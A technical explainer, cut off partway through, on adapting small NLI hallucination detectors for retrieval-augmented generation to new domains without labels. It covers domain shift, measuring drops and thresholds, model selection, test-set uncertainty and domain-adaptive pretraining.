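# Unsupervised domain adaptation of hallucination detectors: continued pretraining, virtual adversarial training, CORAL and DANN

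## How NLI models detect hallucinations, and what changes in a new domain

A hallucination detector is a model that takes a text written by a language model, together with the documents the language model was given, and scores how likely it is that the documents support the text. Small detectors learn this from labelled examples, and they tend to lose accuracy on kinds of text that the examples did not cover. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) techniques aim to recover that accuracy without new labels. A team keeps its labelled examples from the old kind of text (the source domain), collects unlabelled text of the new kind (the target domain), and trains on both. Unlabelled text is easy to collect because a running system produces it continuously, whereas labelling it requires a person to read several pages and look for a single wrong detail.

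Much of the text in need of checking comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a document collection for passages that bear on a user's question, copies the best of them into the prompt, and has a language model write the answer from there. The retrieved passages are the evidence, and the answer, or any part of it that someone wants to check, is the claim. A claim is grounded if everything in it follows from the evidence; otherwise it is ungrounded, or hallucinated. (Grounded does not mean true. A correct date that appears nowhere in the evidence is ungrounded, and a wrong date copied faithfully from a bad document is grounded.)

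Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. *Auto-GDA* (Leemann, Petridis and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements of hallucination rates of 15 to 30% for modern language models with retrieval. A system can block or rewrite an ungrounded answer only if it finishes checking the answer before the user sees it.

### From an evidence–claim pair to a score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To detect hallucinations with an NLI model, one gives it the evidence as the first text and the claim as the second, and treats the claim as grounded if the model predicts entailment.

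The computation starts by joining evidence and claim into one sequence, with a separator token between them. A transformer encoder such as DeBERTa turns the sequence into one vector per token. Each of these vectors depends on all the other tokens, so the vectors for the claim already carry information about the evidence. Pooling then reduces them to a single feature vector *h*, usually by taking the vector at the first position or by averaging. A last linear layer maps *h* to three numbers, and the softmax function (exponentiate each, then divide by the sum) turns those into probabilities. The grounding score *s* and its complement are

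*s*(*e*, *c*) = p(entailment)

1 − *s*(*e*, *c*) = p(neutral) + p(contradiction)

where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim. "Contradicts" and "neither" merge into "ungrounded", because a user who asked for an answer from the documents has no use for either.

The model card of the *hallucination evaluation model*, an open detector from the retrieval software company Vectara, pairs the evidence "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane." with the claim "A person is outdoors, on a horse." Suppose the last layer gives 3.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.5 for contradiction. The exponentials are 20.09, 1.65 and 0.22, which sum to 21.96, so the grounding score is 20.09 / 21.96 = 0.91. The table adds a second claim from the card and a third that is invented. All the model outputs, including those above, are made up but plausible.

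| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is outdoors, on a horse. | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | grounded |
| A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | ungrounded |
| The rider owns the horse. | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | ungrounded |

Detectors can misjudge cases like the third row if their builders handle the neutral class carelessly. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested an off-the-shelf DeBERTa on 2,035 scientific claims and reported a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three verdicts) of 0.32, against 0.79 for the language model Qwen3 8B. The study's rule for combining evidence sentences dropped the neutral probability and compared only entailment with contradiction. Under that rule, the example about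 the horse's owner scores 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 0.7, and the verdict is "supported". With the study's threshold of 0.52, the verdict "not enough evidence" was possible only when entailment's share fell between 0.48 and 0.52, yet it was the right verdict for half of the benchmark. The 0.32 is therefore weak evidence against NLI models themselves.

### Why teams use small models, and whether they still should

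An alternative is to ask a large language model whether the evidence supports the claim. Large models are good at this, but in 2024 they were slow. Leemann and colleagues found that 50 checks took 2.1 seconds with a DeBERTa detector on one GPU and 20.5 seconds with GPT-4o through its API, or roughly 40 and 400 milliseconds per check. A small detector may not need a GPU. Vectara reports that its *HHEM-2.1* takes under 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor when the evidence and claim total 2k tokens.

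By late 2026, the cost part of this argument mostly no longer holds. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested hosted "decision models", which return one of a fixed set of verdicts with a probability and write no text. The grounding test used 2,675 responses from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of responses from six language models in which human annotators marked every unsupported span. The best decision model, Perplexity Decider, matched the generative model gpt-6-sol at just under 83% balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of hallucinated and clean responses classified correctly), and its run cost nine cents, compared with about eleven dollars for gpt-6-sol. However, Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses, compared with 5.9% for gpt-6-sol, though it raised false alarms on only 3.2% of the clean ones,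 compared with 28.8%.

Self-hosting a detector would save little money at nine cents per 2,675 checks, but it would be faster. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured 53 and 81 milliseconds per response for two encoder detectors on an A100 GPU, whereas Perplexity Decider averaged 342 milliseconds on RAGTruth, including network time.

Small encoders compare less well on accuracy. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, fine-tuned several models on RAGTruth's labels and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random grounded claim scores above a random ungrounded one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, scored 0.918 to 0.935 on the benchmark's three tasks. DeBERTa-v3-large scored 0.816 on question answering, 0.630 on summaries and 0.490 on data-to-text, where a model writes prose from structured records.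 These results probably understate how well small encoders can do, since the larger of the two that Rathmayr and colleagues timed, also trained on RAGTruth labels, scored between 0.746 and 0.897 depending on the task. Still, a team choosing a small NLI detector today needs a better reason than saving money, such as tight latency limits or documents that may not leave the organisation's own machines.

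### How deployed inputs differ from training pairs

The standard training set for NLI models is MNLI, a large collection of short premise–hypothesis pairs, typically two single sentences, from several genres of English. RAG inputs are much longer. *LettuceDetect* (2025) reports that RAGTruth examples average 801 tokens, with a maximum of 2,632. Many encoders cannot take inputs of that size, so developers split the evidence into chunks. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) still uses a DeBERTa trained on MNLI, feeds it chunks of at most 300 words, and keeps the best-scoring chunk. Its NLI step, which also compares ten resampled answers, took about 9 seconds per answer on modest GPUs, so a small model does not guarantee a fast check. Leemann and colleagues instead discarded every example above 1,024 tokens, which removed five of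 the ten domains in one of their datasets, so their results provide little evidence about very long documents.

Cutting also fails when a claim rests on facts from two different chunks, and NLI models are weak at combining facts even when they get all of them at once. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang et al., 2025) tested verifiers on claims that need several pieces of evidence together. On claims built from multi-step questions, a large NLI model was right 95% of the time when it predicted entailment, but it recognised only 35% of the supported claims. Language models were instead too lenient. When part of the evidence was missing from a set of elementary science problems, GPT-4o still accepted about two thirds of the claims, apparently using its stored knowledge to fill the gap, while the same NLI model accepted 16.5%. The NLI model's strictness about missing evidence is worth keeping through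 any adaptation.

The claims a deployed detector checks are also longer. An MNLI hypothesis usually makes one statement, while a RAG answer may make a dozen. A single unsupported statement makes the whole answer ungrounded. If each of eight statements has a 0.95 probability of being grounded, independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is grounded is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Consistent with this, *RAGTruth* found that longer responses contain more hallucinations on average.

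A RAG prompt also presents the evidence with fixed phrases, numbered passages and the user's question, in a format that differs between products. For one dataset, Leemann and colleagues wrote a template that introduces the documents with "Here is some information related to the question:". The template doesn't affect whether the claim is grounded, but it changes every input the encoder receives. Specialist vocabulary also changes the inputs, and it does affect their meaning. The datasets used by Leemann and colleagues include court documents and sales emails, and Guo and Yu (2022), in *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models*, note that general-purpose vocabularies capture the terms of specialised fields poorly.

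The errors also look different. Crowd workers wrote MNLI's contradictions on request, and many are blatant. A hallucinating language model writes fluent text in the style of the evidence and may change "may reduce" to "reduces" or attach the right figure to the wrong year. RAGTruth's annotators used four categories, which *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists as evident and subtle conflicts with the evidence, and evident and subtle baseless additions.

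How much accuracy NLI models lose in a new domain varies considerably. Leemann and colleagues cite a gap of up to 20% for NLI models on unseen domains. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which the encoder BERT lost much of its accuracy on NLI pairs unlike its training set. It also describes a shift between subdomains that lowered the F1 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by only about 2%.

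### The adaptation problem, stated formally

A domain, for this purpose, is a probability distribution over triples (*e*, *c*, *y*) of evidence, claim and label, with *y* = 1 for grounded and *y* = 0 for ungrounded. The source distribution pₛ supplies *N* labelled triples. The target distribution pₜ supplies *J* pairs (*e*, *c*) whose labels nobody has recorded. The aim is a detector *f* with low target error,

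Rₜ(*f*) = E[ ℓ(*f*(*e*, *c*), *y*) ], averaged over triples from pₜ,

where ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the detector gives the correct label a low probability. Without target labels, no one can compute Rₜ or train on it directly. What a method can do is lower the source error Rₛ, which is the same average over pₛ, and use the target pairs to make it likelier that a low source error carries over.

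Guo and Yu observe that work on UDA often assumes plenty of unlabelled data. Leemann and colleagues focus on small *J*, and they also use a few labelled target examples (as few as 30) to choose settings such as penalty weights. This is common and hard to avoid, but it means that "unsupervised" adaptation usually uses a small number of target labels.

Whether a low source error carries over depends on what differs between pₛ and pₜ. Any such distribution factors into the inputs and the labelling rule:

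p(*e*, *c*, *y*) = p(*e*, *c*) · p(*y* | *e*, *c*)

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input does not. Suppose a detector trained on MNLI is applied to summaries of court rulings. The evidence "The court dismissed the appeal" supports the claim "The appeal failed" in both domains, but such sentences are much more common in the new one. Leemann and colleagues assume covariate shift because entailment is the same relation everywhere. That is reasonable for entailment in the abstract but less safe for human labels, which depend on annotation guidelines. If the evidence mentions Paris and the claim says "Paris, the capital of France", annotators may accept the addition as common knowledge under one set of guidelines and mark it as baseless under another. If the guidelines differ between domains in this way, the labelling rule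 has changed, and the change can't be detected from unlabelled text.

**Label shift** is a change in p(*y*), the share of grounded claims. In its strict form, the distribution of claims within each class stays the same. Swapping the language model behind a RAG system comes close to this. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's on RAGTruth's question-answering task.

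At these hallucination rates, a detector with a fixed threshold that catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones would be correct in 89% of its flags on Llama-2-7B's output but only 27% on GPT-4's. ROC-AUC would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, which strict label shift does not change. Something similar happened to a detector that Rathmayr and colleagues built from the internal states of a second language model. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.763 over all of RAGTruth's test responses but about 0.40 on the two generators with hallucination rates near 10%, although its ROC-AUC on those two stayed above 0.81. A new domain tends to bring both shifts, since new documents and tasks also change how often the generator hallucinates.

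### Four methods, by what they change

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) changes the model's starting weights. It continues language-model training, such as predicting masked words, on unlabelled target text before the model learns the detection task from source labels.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) makes a model's predictions smoother by penalizing how much they change under the small input perturbation that affects them most.

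The other two methods bring the source and target **feature distributions** closer together, and both work on the pooled vector *h*. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises the difference between the covariance matrices of the source and target features. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to predict an input's domain from *h*, while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. In their basic forms, both methods ignore *y* when comparing the domains, so they treat a difference in the share of grounded claims as a mismatch to remove, just like a difference in prompt template.

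## Measuring the shift and setting up a fair test

Before trying any of the four methods, a team needs to know how much accuracy its detector loses in the new domain and how much of that loss better training could recover. Both measurements need labelled target pairs. Adaptation can do without target labels during training, but testing whether it worked requires a labelled target test set that is not used for any training or tuning decision.

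### The drop from source to target

The obvious measurement is to test the detector on held-out source pairs, test it again on target pairs, and subtract. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the result the source drop and show that it mixes two things. The detector may transfer badly, or the target may simply be harder, so that even a model trained on target labels would score lower there. They therefore also compute a target drop, which is the score of a model trained and tested on the target minus the score of the source-trained model on the target:

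source drop = target drop + (in-domain source score − in-domain target score)

The target drop is the part that adaptation could plausibly recover.

On NLI, the source and target drops were both small. Calderon and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large on each of five MNLI genres and tested it on all five. F1 averaged 90.4 within a genre and 88.9 across genres, and the worst source and target drops were 5.5 and 3.1 points. Across the models they fine-tuned for NLI, the source drop had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the difference in difficulty between the source and target genres, so a large source drop mostly meant that the target genre was harder.

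Another kind of detector lost far more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied detectors that read a language model's internal activations and never compare a claim with evidence. For each of six domains, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a small set of neurons whether the model's answer is wrong. Over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ROC-AUC averaged 0.783 when the training and test domains matched and 0.563 when they differed. The 95% intervals were 0.742 to 0.821 and 0.545 to 0.581, and every model showed a gap of at least 0.16. Their full grid of results makes it possible to work out both drops for any pair of domains:

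| Trained on → tested on | In-domain, source | Across domains | In-domain, target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions → code | 0.861 | 0.510 | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.075 |
| Legal → science | 0.796 | 0.698 | 0.802 | 0.098 | 0.104 |
| Financial → general questions | 0.811 | 0.526 | 0.861 | 0.285 | 0.335 |

In the first row, even a detector trained on code reaches only 0.585 ROC-AUC on code, so perfect adaptation would probably gain less than 0.1, although the row looks like a catastrophic failure to transfer. In the last row, the target is easier than the source, so the drop from the source score understates the problem.

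These figures suggest that NLI detectors could also do worse in a new domain, but they can't be used to predict the size of the drop. The six domains also differ in task, from answering trivia questions to judging the sentiment of financial phrases and spotting vulnerable code, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination whether or not the evidence supports it. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) kept the task fixed at question answering and found that signals from internal activations transferred across datasets and languages for most of the six models tested, though by varying amounts. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol and also found that effectiveness varied with the scenario and the model that wrote the text. A team therefore has to measure the drop for its own detector and pair of domains.

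### How different the inputs are

Comparing the inputs takes no grounding labels. One mixes equal numbers of source and target pairs, marks each with its domain, trains a classifier to tell the domains apart, and records its error rate ε on held-out pairs. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) sets out this recipe, which goes back to Ben-David and colleagues in 2006. The result is the proxy A-distance:

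d = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. If the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs wrong, the error ε is 0.05 and the distance d is 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8.

The measured distance depends on the classifier's input. CORAL and DANN act on the pooled vector *h*, so the natural choice is to compute the distance on *h* from a detector trained on source labels. *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021) did much the same for sentiment analysis, training a support vector machine on BERT's first-position vectors from 2,000 texts per domain.

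A distance of 1.8 may overstate the problem, because the domain classifier can use any difference between source and target, including ones unrelated to grounding. If every target prompt opens with the same template sentence and no source prompt does, the distance can be near 2 even when the detector handles both formats equally well. It helps to check which inputs the classifier separates most easily. If the template is what distinguishes them, the team can rewrite the source prompts in the target's format and measure again before trying anything more elaborate.

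Theory does not turn the distance into a prediction either. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues, as Karouzos and colleagues present it, is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + *C*

where *C* is the combined error on the two domains of the best single model for both. (The distance in the theorem is a related quantity that the proxy only approximates.) At a distance of 1.8 the middle term is 0.9, so the bound permits almost any target error. A small distance gives no guarantee, because *C* is large when annotators in the two domains follow different rules.

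The distance is a moderate predictor of which new domains will hurt performance. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) correlated it with the drop in performance over 130 adaptation scenarios and got 0.43 for named-entity recognition, 0.48 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.54 for sentiment. The nearest evidence for NLI is weaker. Calderon and colleagues used a different measure, the divergence between word frequencies, and found correlations of 0.02 with the source drop and 0.16 with the target drop, although performance dropped little across MNLI's genres, so there was little to predict.

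The distance is much less useful for judging which training method has worked. Karouzos and colleagues trained BERT in four ways on the same twelve pairs of product-review domains and found no correlation between the distance and target accuracy. Their most accurate method produced about the same distance as training on source data alone. A team that reports a smaller distance after adaptation has shown that the features moved, but still needs to test whether the detector improved.

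### Ranking and thresholds

A detector can fail in a new domain because it ranks claims badly, or because it ranks them well but its threshold is in the wrong place. These failures need different fixes, and ROC-AUC reflects only the first.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how misleading thresholds can be. The study applied six detection methods to 600 answers from four small language models, 200 in each of three domains. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge, 74% of the search queries in Natural Questions and 93% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one domain and applied it to the others. The table gives the average F1 over the six methods. The last row is calculated for a detector that flags every answer. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the hallucination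 rate *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge (2.5%) | Natural Questions (74%) | TruthfulQA (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds appear to transfer well between the two domains with many hallucinations and to fail on the third. As Cherif concludes, this pattern mostly follows the hallucination rates. The last row supports this, because the scores of 0.82 and 0.85 look high but are below what a detector with no skill would get.

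HalluScan's NLI detector, a DeBERTa model, had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on Natural Questions. At 0.41, it ranks wrong answers as slightly safer than right ones, which moving the threshold cannot fix. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is separate from ranking. The best-calibrated method in the study had a ROC-AUC of only 0.527.

A useful report gives ROC-AUC to measure how well the detector ranks answers, and F1 or balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed on source data. Alongside the F1 or balanced accuracy, it gives the target's hallucination rate and the score a detector would get by flagging every answer. The area under the precision–recall curve is a poor substitute for ROC-AUC here because it changes with the hallucination rate. Alansari and colleagues attribute their high values on that measure largely to test sets in which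 most answers were hallucinated.

### Three models to compare against

The first comparison is with the unadapted model, the detector as it stood before the project began. Beating it matters to the product, but the gain may come entirely from further training on source labels, which adaptation usually includes. A source-only control separates the effect of that training from the effect of adaptation. It starts from the same weights as the adapted detector and trains on the same source labels for the same number of steps, with the same tuning effort, but without the adaptation method. A target-supervised reference, trained on labelled target data, shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

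In an invented example, the unadapted detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.74 on the target, the control 0.79, the adapted model 0.80 and the reference 0.88. The adapted model scores 0.06 higher than the unadapted detector. The adaptation method contributed 0.01 of that gain, the difference between the adapted model and the control, out of a possible 0.09, the difference between the reference and the control.

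The control is often hard to beat. In the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, BERT trained only on source reviews averaged 89.9% accuracy on the target, while R-PERL, a published adaptation method also built on BERT, had reported 87.5%. (The Auto-GDA comparison of adaptation methods for grounding lacks such a control.)

The reference matters just as much for interpreting a null result. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested classical adaptation methods on sentence embeddings from two text collections. On 20 Newsgroups, source training gave an accuracy of 0.59 and target training 1.00, and the best adaptation method reached 0.97. On Amazon reviews, source training gave 0.70 and target training 0.73, and none of the 19 methods that ran scored above 0.70. Because source and target training differed by only 0.03 on Amazon reviews, the failure there is weak evidence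 against the methods.

A reference model trained on few target labels can score below one trained on plentiful source data, so it is not a strict ceiling. Calderon and colleagues saw negative target drops in many of their experiments. The reference also requires target labels, which a team doing unsupervised adaptation does not have. A team with several labelled domains can instead test the whole procedure by treating one of them as the unlabelled target.

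### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the weight of its penalty and the number of training steps. According to *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), most UDA papers select checkpoints by their accuracy on target labels, which UDA assumes are unavailable. These results show what a method can do with ideal tuning, and a team without labels should expect worse results.

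The simplest fair alternative is to pick the settings with the lowest error on held-out source data. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that source error is a heavily biased estimate of target error when the domains are far apart. Selecting on source error would also tend to favour a penalty weight of zero whenever adaptation reduces source accuracy.

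Importance weighting corrects the bias by counting source pairs more heavily when they resemble target pairs. The domain classifier from the previous step supplies the weights. With equal numbers of pairs from each domain, the weight of a source pair is

*w* = p(target | *h*) / p(source | *h*)

A source pair that the classifier considers 80% likely to come from the target has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one at 5% has a weight of about 0.05. Under covariate shift, the weighted average of the source losses is an unbiased estimate of the target error, provided the source covers every kind of input found in the target. The estimate becomes unstable when the domains barely overlap, because most source pairs then have weights near zero and a handful determine the result. Deep embedded validation (You et al.) computes the weights on adapted features, where the domains overlap more, and adds a correction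 that reduces the variance.

Other scores measure the model's behaviour on target text. Prediction entropy favours models that make confident predictions, but a detector that labels every claim grounded with full confidence would get a perfect score. Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target pairs. It then adapts back from those labels to the source and compares the resulting predictions with the true source labels.

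Lalou et al. measured how well such scores track true target accuracy across their datasets and methods. The correlation was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and at most 0.06 for prediction entropy and deep embedded validation. Even the better two predicted accuracy only loosely, since a score near 1 went with accuracies anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. You et al. had reported that deep embedded validation worked almost as well as selecting models with target labels. The results may differ because Lalou et al. worked mainly with classical methods on fixed features. They also left circular validation out of their neural-network experiments because it requires training every candidate twice.

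A more recent approach compares candidate models with one another. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used several label-free scores to shortlist models from each adaptation method. They combined the shortlisted models' predictions into a reference answer for each target image, then selected the model that agreed most with those answers. This worked better than the individual scores on brain and chest scans, but grounding detectors trained on the same source data may share the same mistakes, in which case the method would favor detectors that make them.

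Fixing the settings in advance is simpler and sometimes good enough. When Karouzos and colleagues trained their method for a fixed ten epochs, it averaged 91.75% on the target, compared with 91.30% when they stopped training at the lowest source loss.

Many teams will prefer to label a few dozen target pairs and tune on those, as Leemann et al. did. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) accepts a small labelled set as reasonable where label-free criteria fail. Karouzos et al. call this setup semi-supervised because target labels influence which model the team deploys. You et al. object that labels good enough for tuning might be more useful for training. A fair comparison tunes the source-only control on the same labelled pairs, trains it on them in a separate run, and reports the number of pairs.

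### What the test set can resolve

Differences between adaptation methods are often a point or two of ROC-AUC, and a small test set cannot detect them. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of a ROC-AUC of *A*, measured on *n*₁ grounded and *n*₀ ungrounded claims:

SE² = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random grounded claims both score above one random ungrounded claim. *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one grounded claim scores above two ungrounded ones.

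A detector with *A* = 0.80 has *Q*₁ = 0.667, *Q*₂ = 0.711 and *A*² = 0.64. On a test set of 65 pairs, assumed to split into 32 grounded and 33 ungrounded, the numerator is 0.16 + 31 × 0.0267 + 32 × 0.0711 = 3.26, the denominator is 32 × 33 = 1,056, and the standard error is √0.00309, or about 0.056. The 95% interval is roughly ±0.11, from 0.69 to 0.91. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about 2,000 pairs. With 30 labelled pairs for tuning, split evenly, the interval is ±0.16, far too wide to choose between two similar penalty weights.

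Two detectors tested on the same pairs tend to make errors on the same ones, so the difference between their scores is less uncertain than either score alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.056 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.035, which still gives an interval of ±0.07. Bootstrapping can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the test pairs with replacement many times and computing the difference between the two detectors on each resample. If several claims come from one document, the resampling should draw whole documents, since those claims are not independent.

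The number of examples in the rarer class limits how precisely ROC-AUC can be estimated. One detector in HalluScan had a ROC-AUC of 0.932 on ARC-Challenge, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976, but only five of the 200 answers were hallucinated. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.15. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling can only reuse the same five hallucinations, which happened to have similar scores.

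Results also vary with the random seed used for training, which is a separate source of error. A new seed changes the order of the examples and any newly initialised weights. Over five runs, Karouzos and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.65 accuracy points for source-only training and 1.53 for adversarial training, so a single lucky run could make the less stable method look better. Using more seeds reduces this error but not the test-set error. If five runs score between 0.79 and 0.81 on the same 65 pairs, training is stable, but the detector's true ROC-AUC on the target could still be 0.70 or 0.90.

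## Domain-adaptive pretraining: further language modelling on target text

An encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa learns general English from a large body of unlabelled text before anyone trains it to detect hallucinations. DAPT continues that training on text from the target domain, in four steps:

1. Take the encoder without its classification layer and put a word-prediction layer on top.
2. Split the unlabelled target text into tokens and pick about 15% of them at random. In BERT's recipe, 80% of the picked tokens become a mask symbol, 10% become a random token and 10% stay as they are.
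3. Train the model to predict the original token at every picked position.
4. Discard the word-prediction layer, attach a classifier to the pooled vector *h*, and fine-tune the whole model on labelled source pairs.

Step 3 minimises the masked-language-modelling loss,

L_MLM = − Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x̃*), summed over the picked positions *i*,

where *x*ᵢ is the original token and *x̃* is the text after masking. Suppose the target text is "The court dismissed the appeal" and the mask hides "appeal". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the position contributes −log 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss. After more training on court rulings the probability might be 0.6, and the contribution would fall to 0.51. Reported losses are usually averages over the picked positions.

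For a detector, the natural training text is the full input, with evidence and claim together. The model can then often use the evidence to predict a hidden word in the claim, which helps train it to compare the two. But some target claims are hallucinated. If the evidence gives the year as 2018 and the claim gives it as 2019, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 2019. The detector still learns which claims count as grounded only from source labels.

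DAPT therefore assumes that familiarity with the target's vocabulary and style helps in judging entailment there, and that this familiarity remains after step 4, when the encoder is trained only on source text. The first assumption is easy to believe for specialised text. For example, "The panel affirmed" supports "The appeal failed", and a model trained on thousands of rulings is more likely to represent the two sentences in compatible ways. The second is less certain, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that step 3 adjusted. However, DAPT never compares the features of the two domains, so a difference in their shares of grounded claims does not directly harm it.

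### Billions of tokens or a few thousand texts

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested DAPT on RoBERTa with four corpora: 7.55 billion tokens of biomedical papers, 8.10 billion of computer science papers, 6.66 billion of news and 2.11 billion of Amazon reviews. They trained RoBERTa for 12,500 steps on each corpus, roughly one pass, then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks per domain. To control for the extra training, they also fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa further pretrained on text from an unrelated domain. The table gives F1 for five of the eight tasks, averaged over five seeds.

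| Task | No DAPT | DAPT on the task's domain | DAPT on an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Film review sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Continued pretraining on unrelated text lowered F1 on five of the eight tasks and raised it on two, so extra training alone does not explain the gains in the middle column. The 12-point gain on citations comes from a test set of only 139 items, and the gain on the development set was 1.9 points. The 2.3-point gain on chemical–protein relations is better supported, with 3,469 test items. DAPT helped more consistently in domains far from RoBERTa's original training text. It did not help on news topics, since that text already included plenty of news.

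All of these experiments used target-domain labels for fine-tuning. A team without target labels has to fine-tune its detector on source pairs, and the study gives no evidence on whether the detector would then keep the knowledge from step 3.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), which uses the same loss on far less text. The model trains only on the unlabelled inputs of the task's own training set, for 100 passes with a new random mask each time. TAPT scored higher than DAPT on five of the eight tasks, though by only 0.1 points on two of them. DAPT followed by TAPT scored best on seven tasks, and its gap to the best score on the eighth was within noise.

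An experiment with medical abstracts compared pretraining texts that differed in amount and relevance. The task was to label each sentence by its role, such as "methods" or "results", using 500 labelled training examples. F1 was 79.3 without further pretraining, 79.8 after TAPT on those 500 examples, and 82.5 after DAPT on 25 million documents. TAPT on 180,000 unlabelled examples from the same collection reached 83.4, using less than 1% as many documents as DAPT.

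That last result is the most relevant for a team with a running RAG system, because its logs contain a growing amount of text from the right domain and task. A team with few logs but a large document collection can select text from the collection instead. When the researchers added the 500 nearest neighbours of each task example from the biomedical corpus, F1 rose to 81.7. Text from the right domain but the wrong task works less well. On chemical–protein relations, TAPT on the sentence-role data gave an F1 2.2 points lower than TAPT on the task's own text. By analogy, continued pretraining for a detector should probably include complete prompts and answers as well as their source documents.

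Leemann and colleagues used the name DAPT for something closer in scale to TAPT. They took the encoder out of a trained DeBERTa detector and made one pass over the target training texts, with 10% of tokens masked and a limit of 1,024 tokens per text. They then fine-tuned it for one pass over MNLI and repeated the experiment three times. Their four target datasets had 171, 2,578, 2,671 and 3,661 training texts, so even the largest allowed at most

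3,661 × 1,024 × 0.10 ≈ 375,000 masked tokens.

The smallest allowed about 17,500 predictions. The actual numbers are lower because many texts are shorter than the limit. One pass over Gururangan and colleagues' biomedical corpus, with 15% of tokens masked, gives more than 1.1 billion predictions. TAPT's 100 passes over the same 3,661 texts would have given up to 56 million. The learning rate was also at most a tenth of Gururangan and colleagues' peak rate.

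Part of such a short run may also go into training a new word-prediction layer, because a classification layer replaced the detector's original one. A disappointing result from one light pass is therefore limited evidence that a longer run on more text would not help.

### Keeping the masking loss during fine-tuning

One way to protect what the model learned in step 3 is to continue predicting masked target words throughout step 4. UDALM, the method of Karouzos and colleagues, starts with ordinary DAPT and then fine-tunes on mixed batches. The source examples go in unmasked and train the classifier, while the target examples go in masked and train word prediction. The loss is

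L = λ · L_class(source) + (1 − λ) · L_MLM(target), with λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*),

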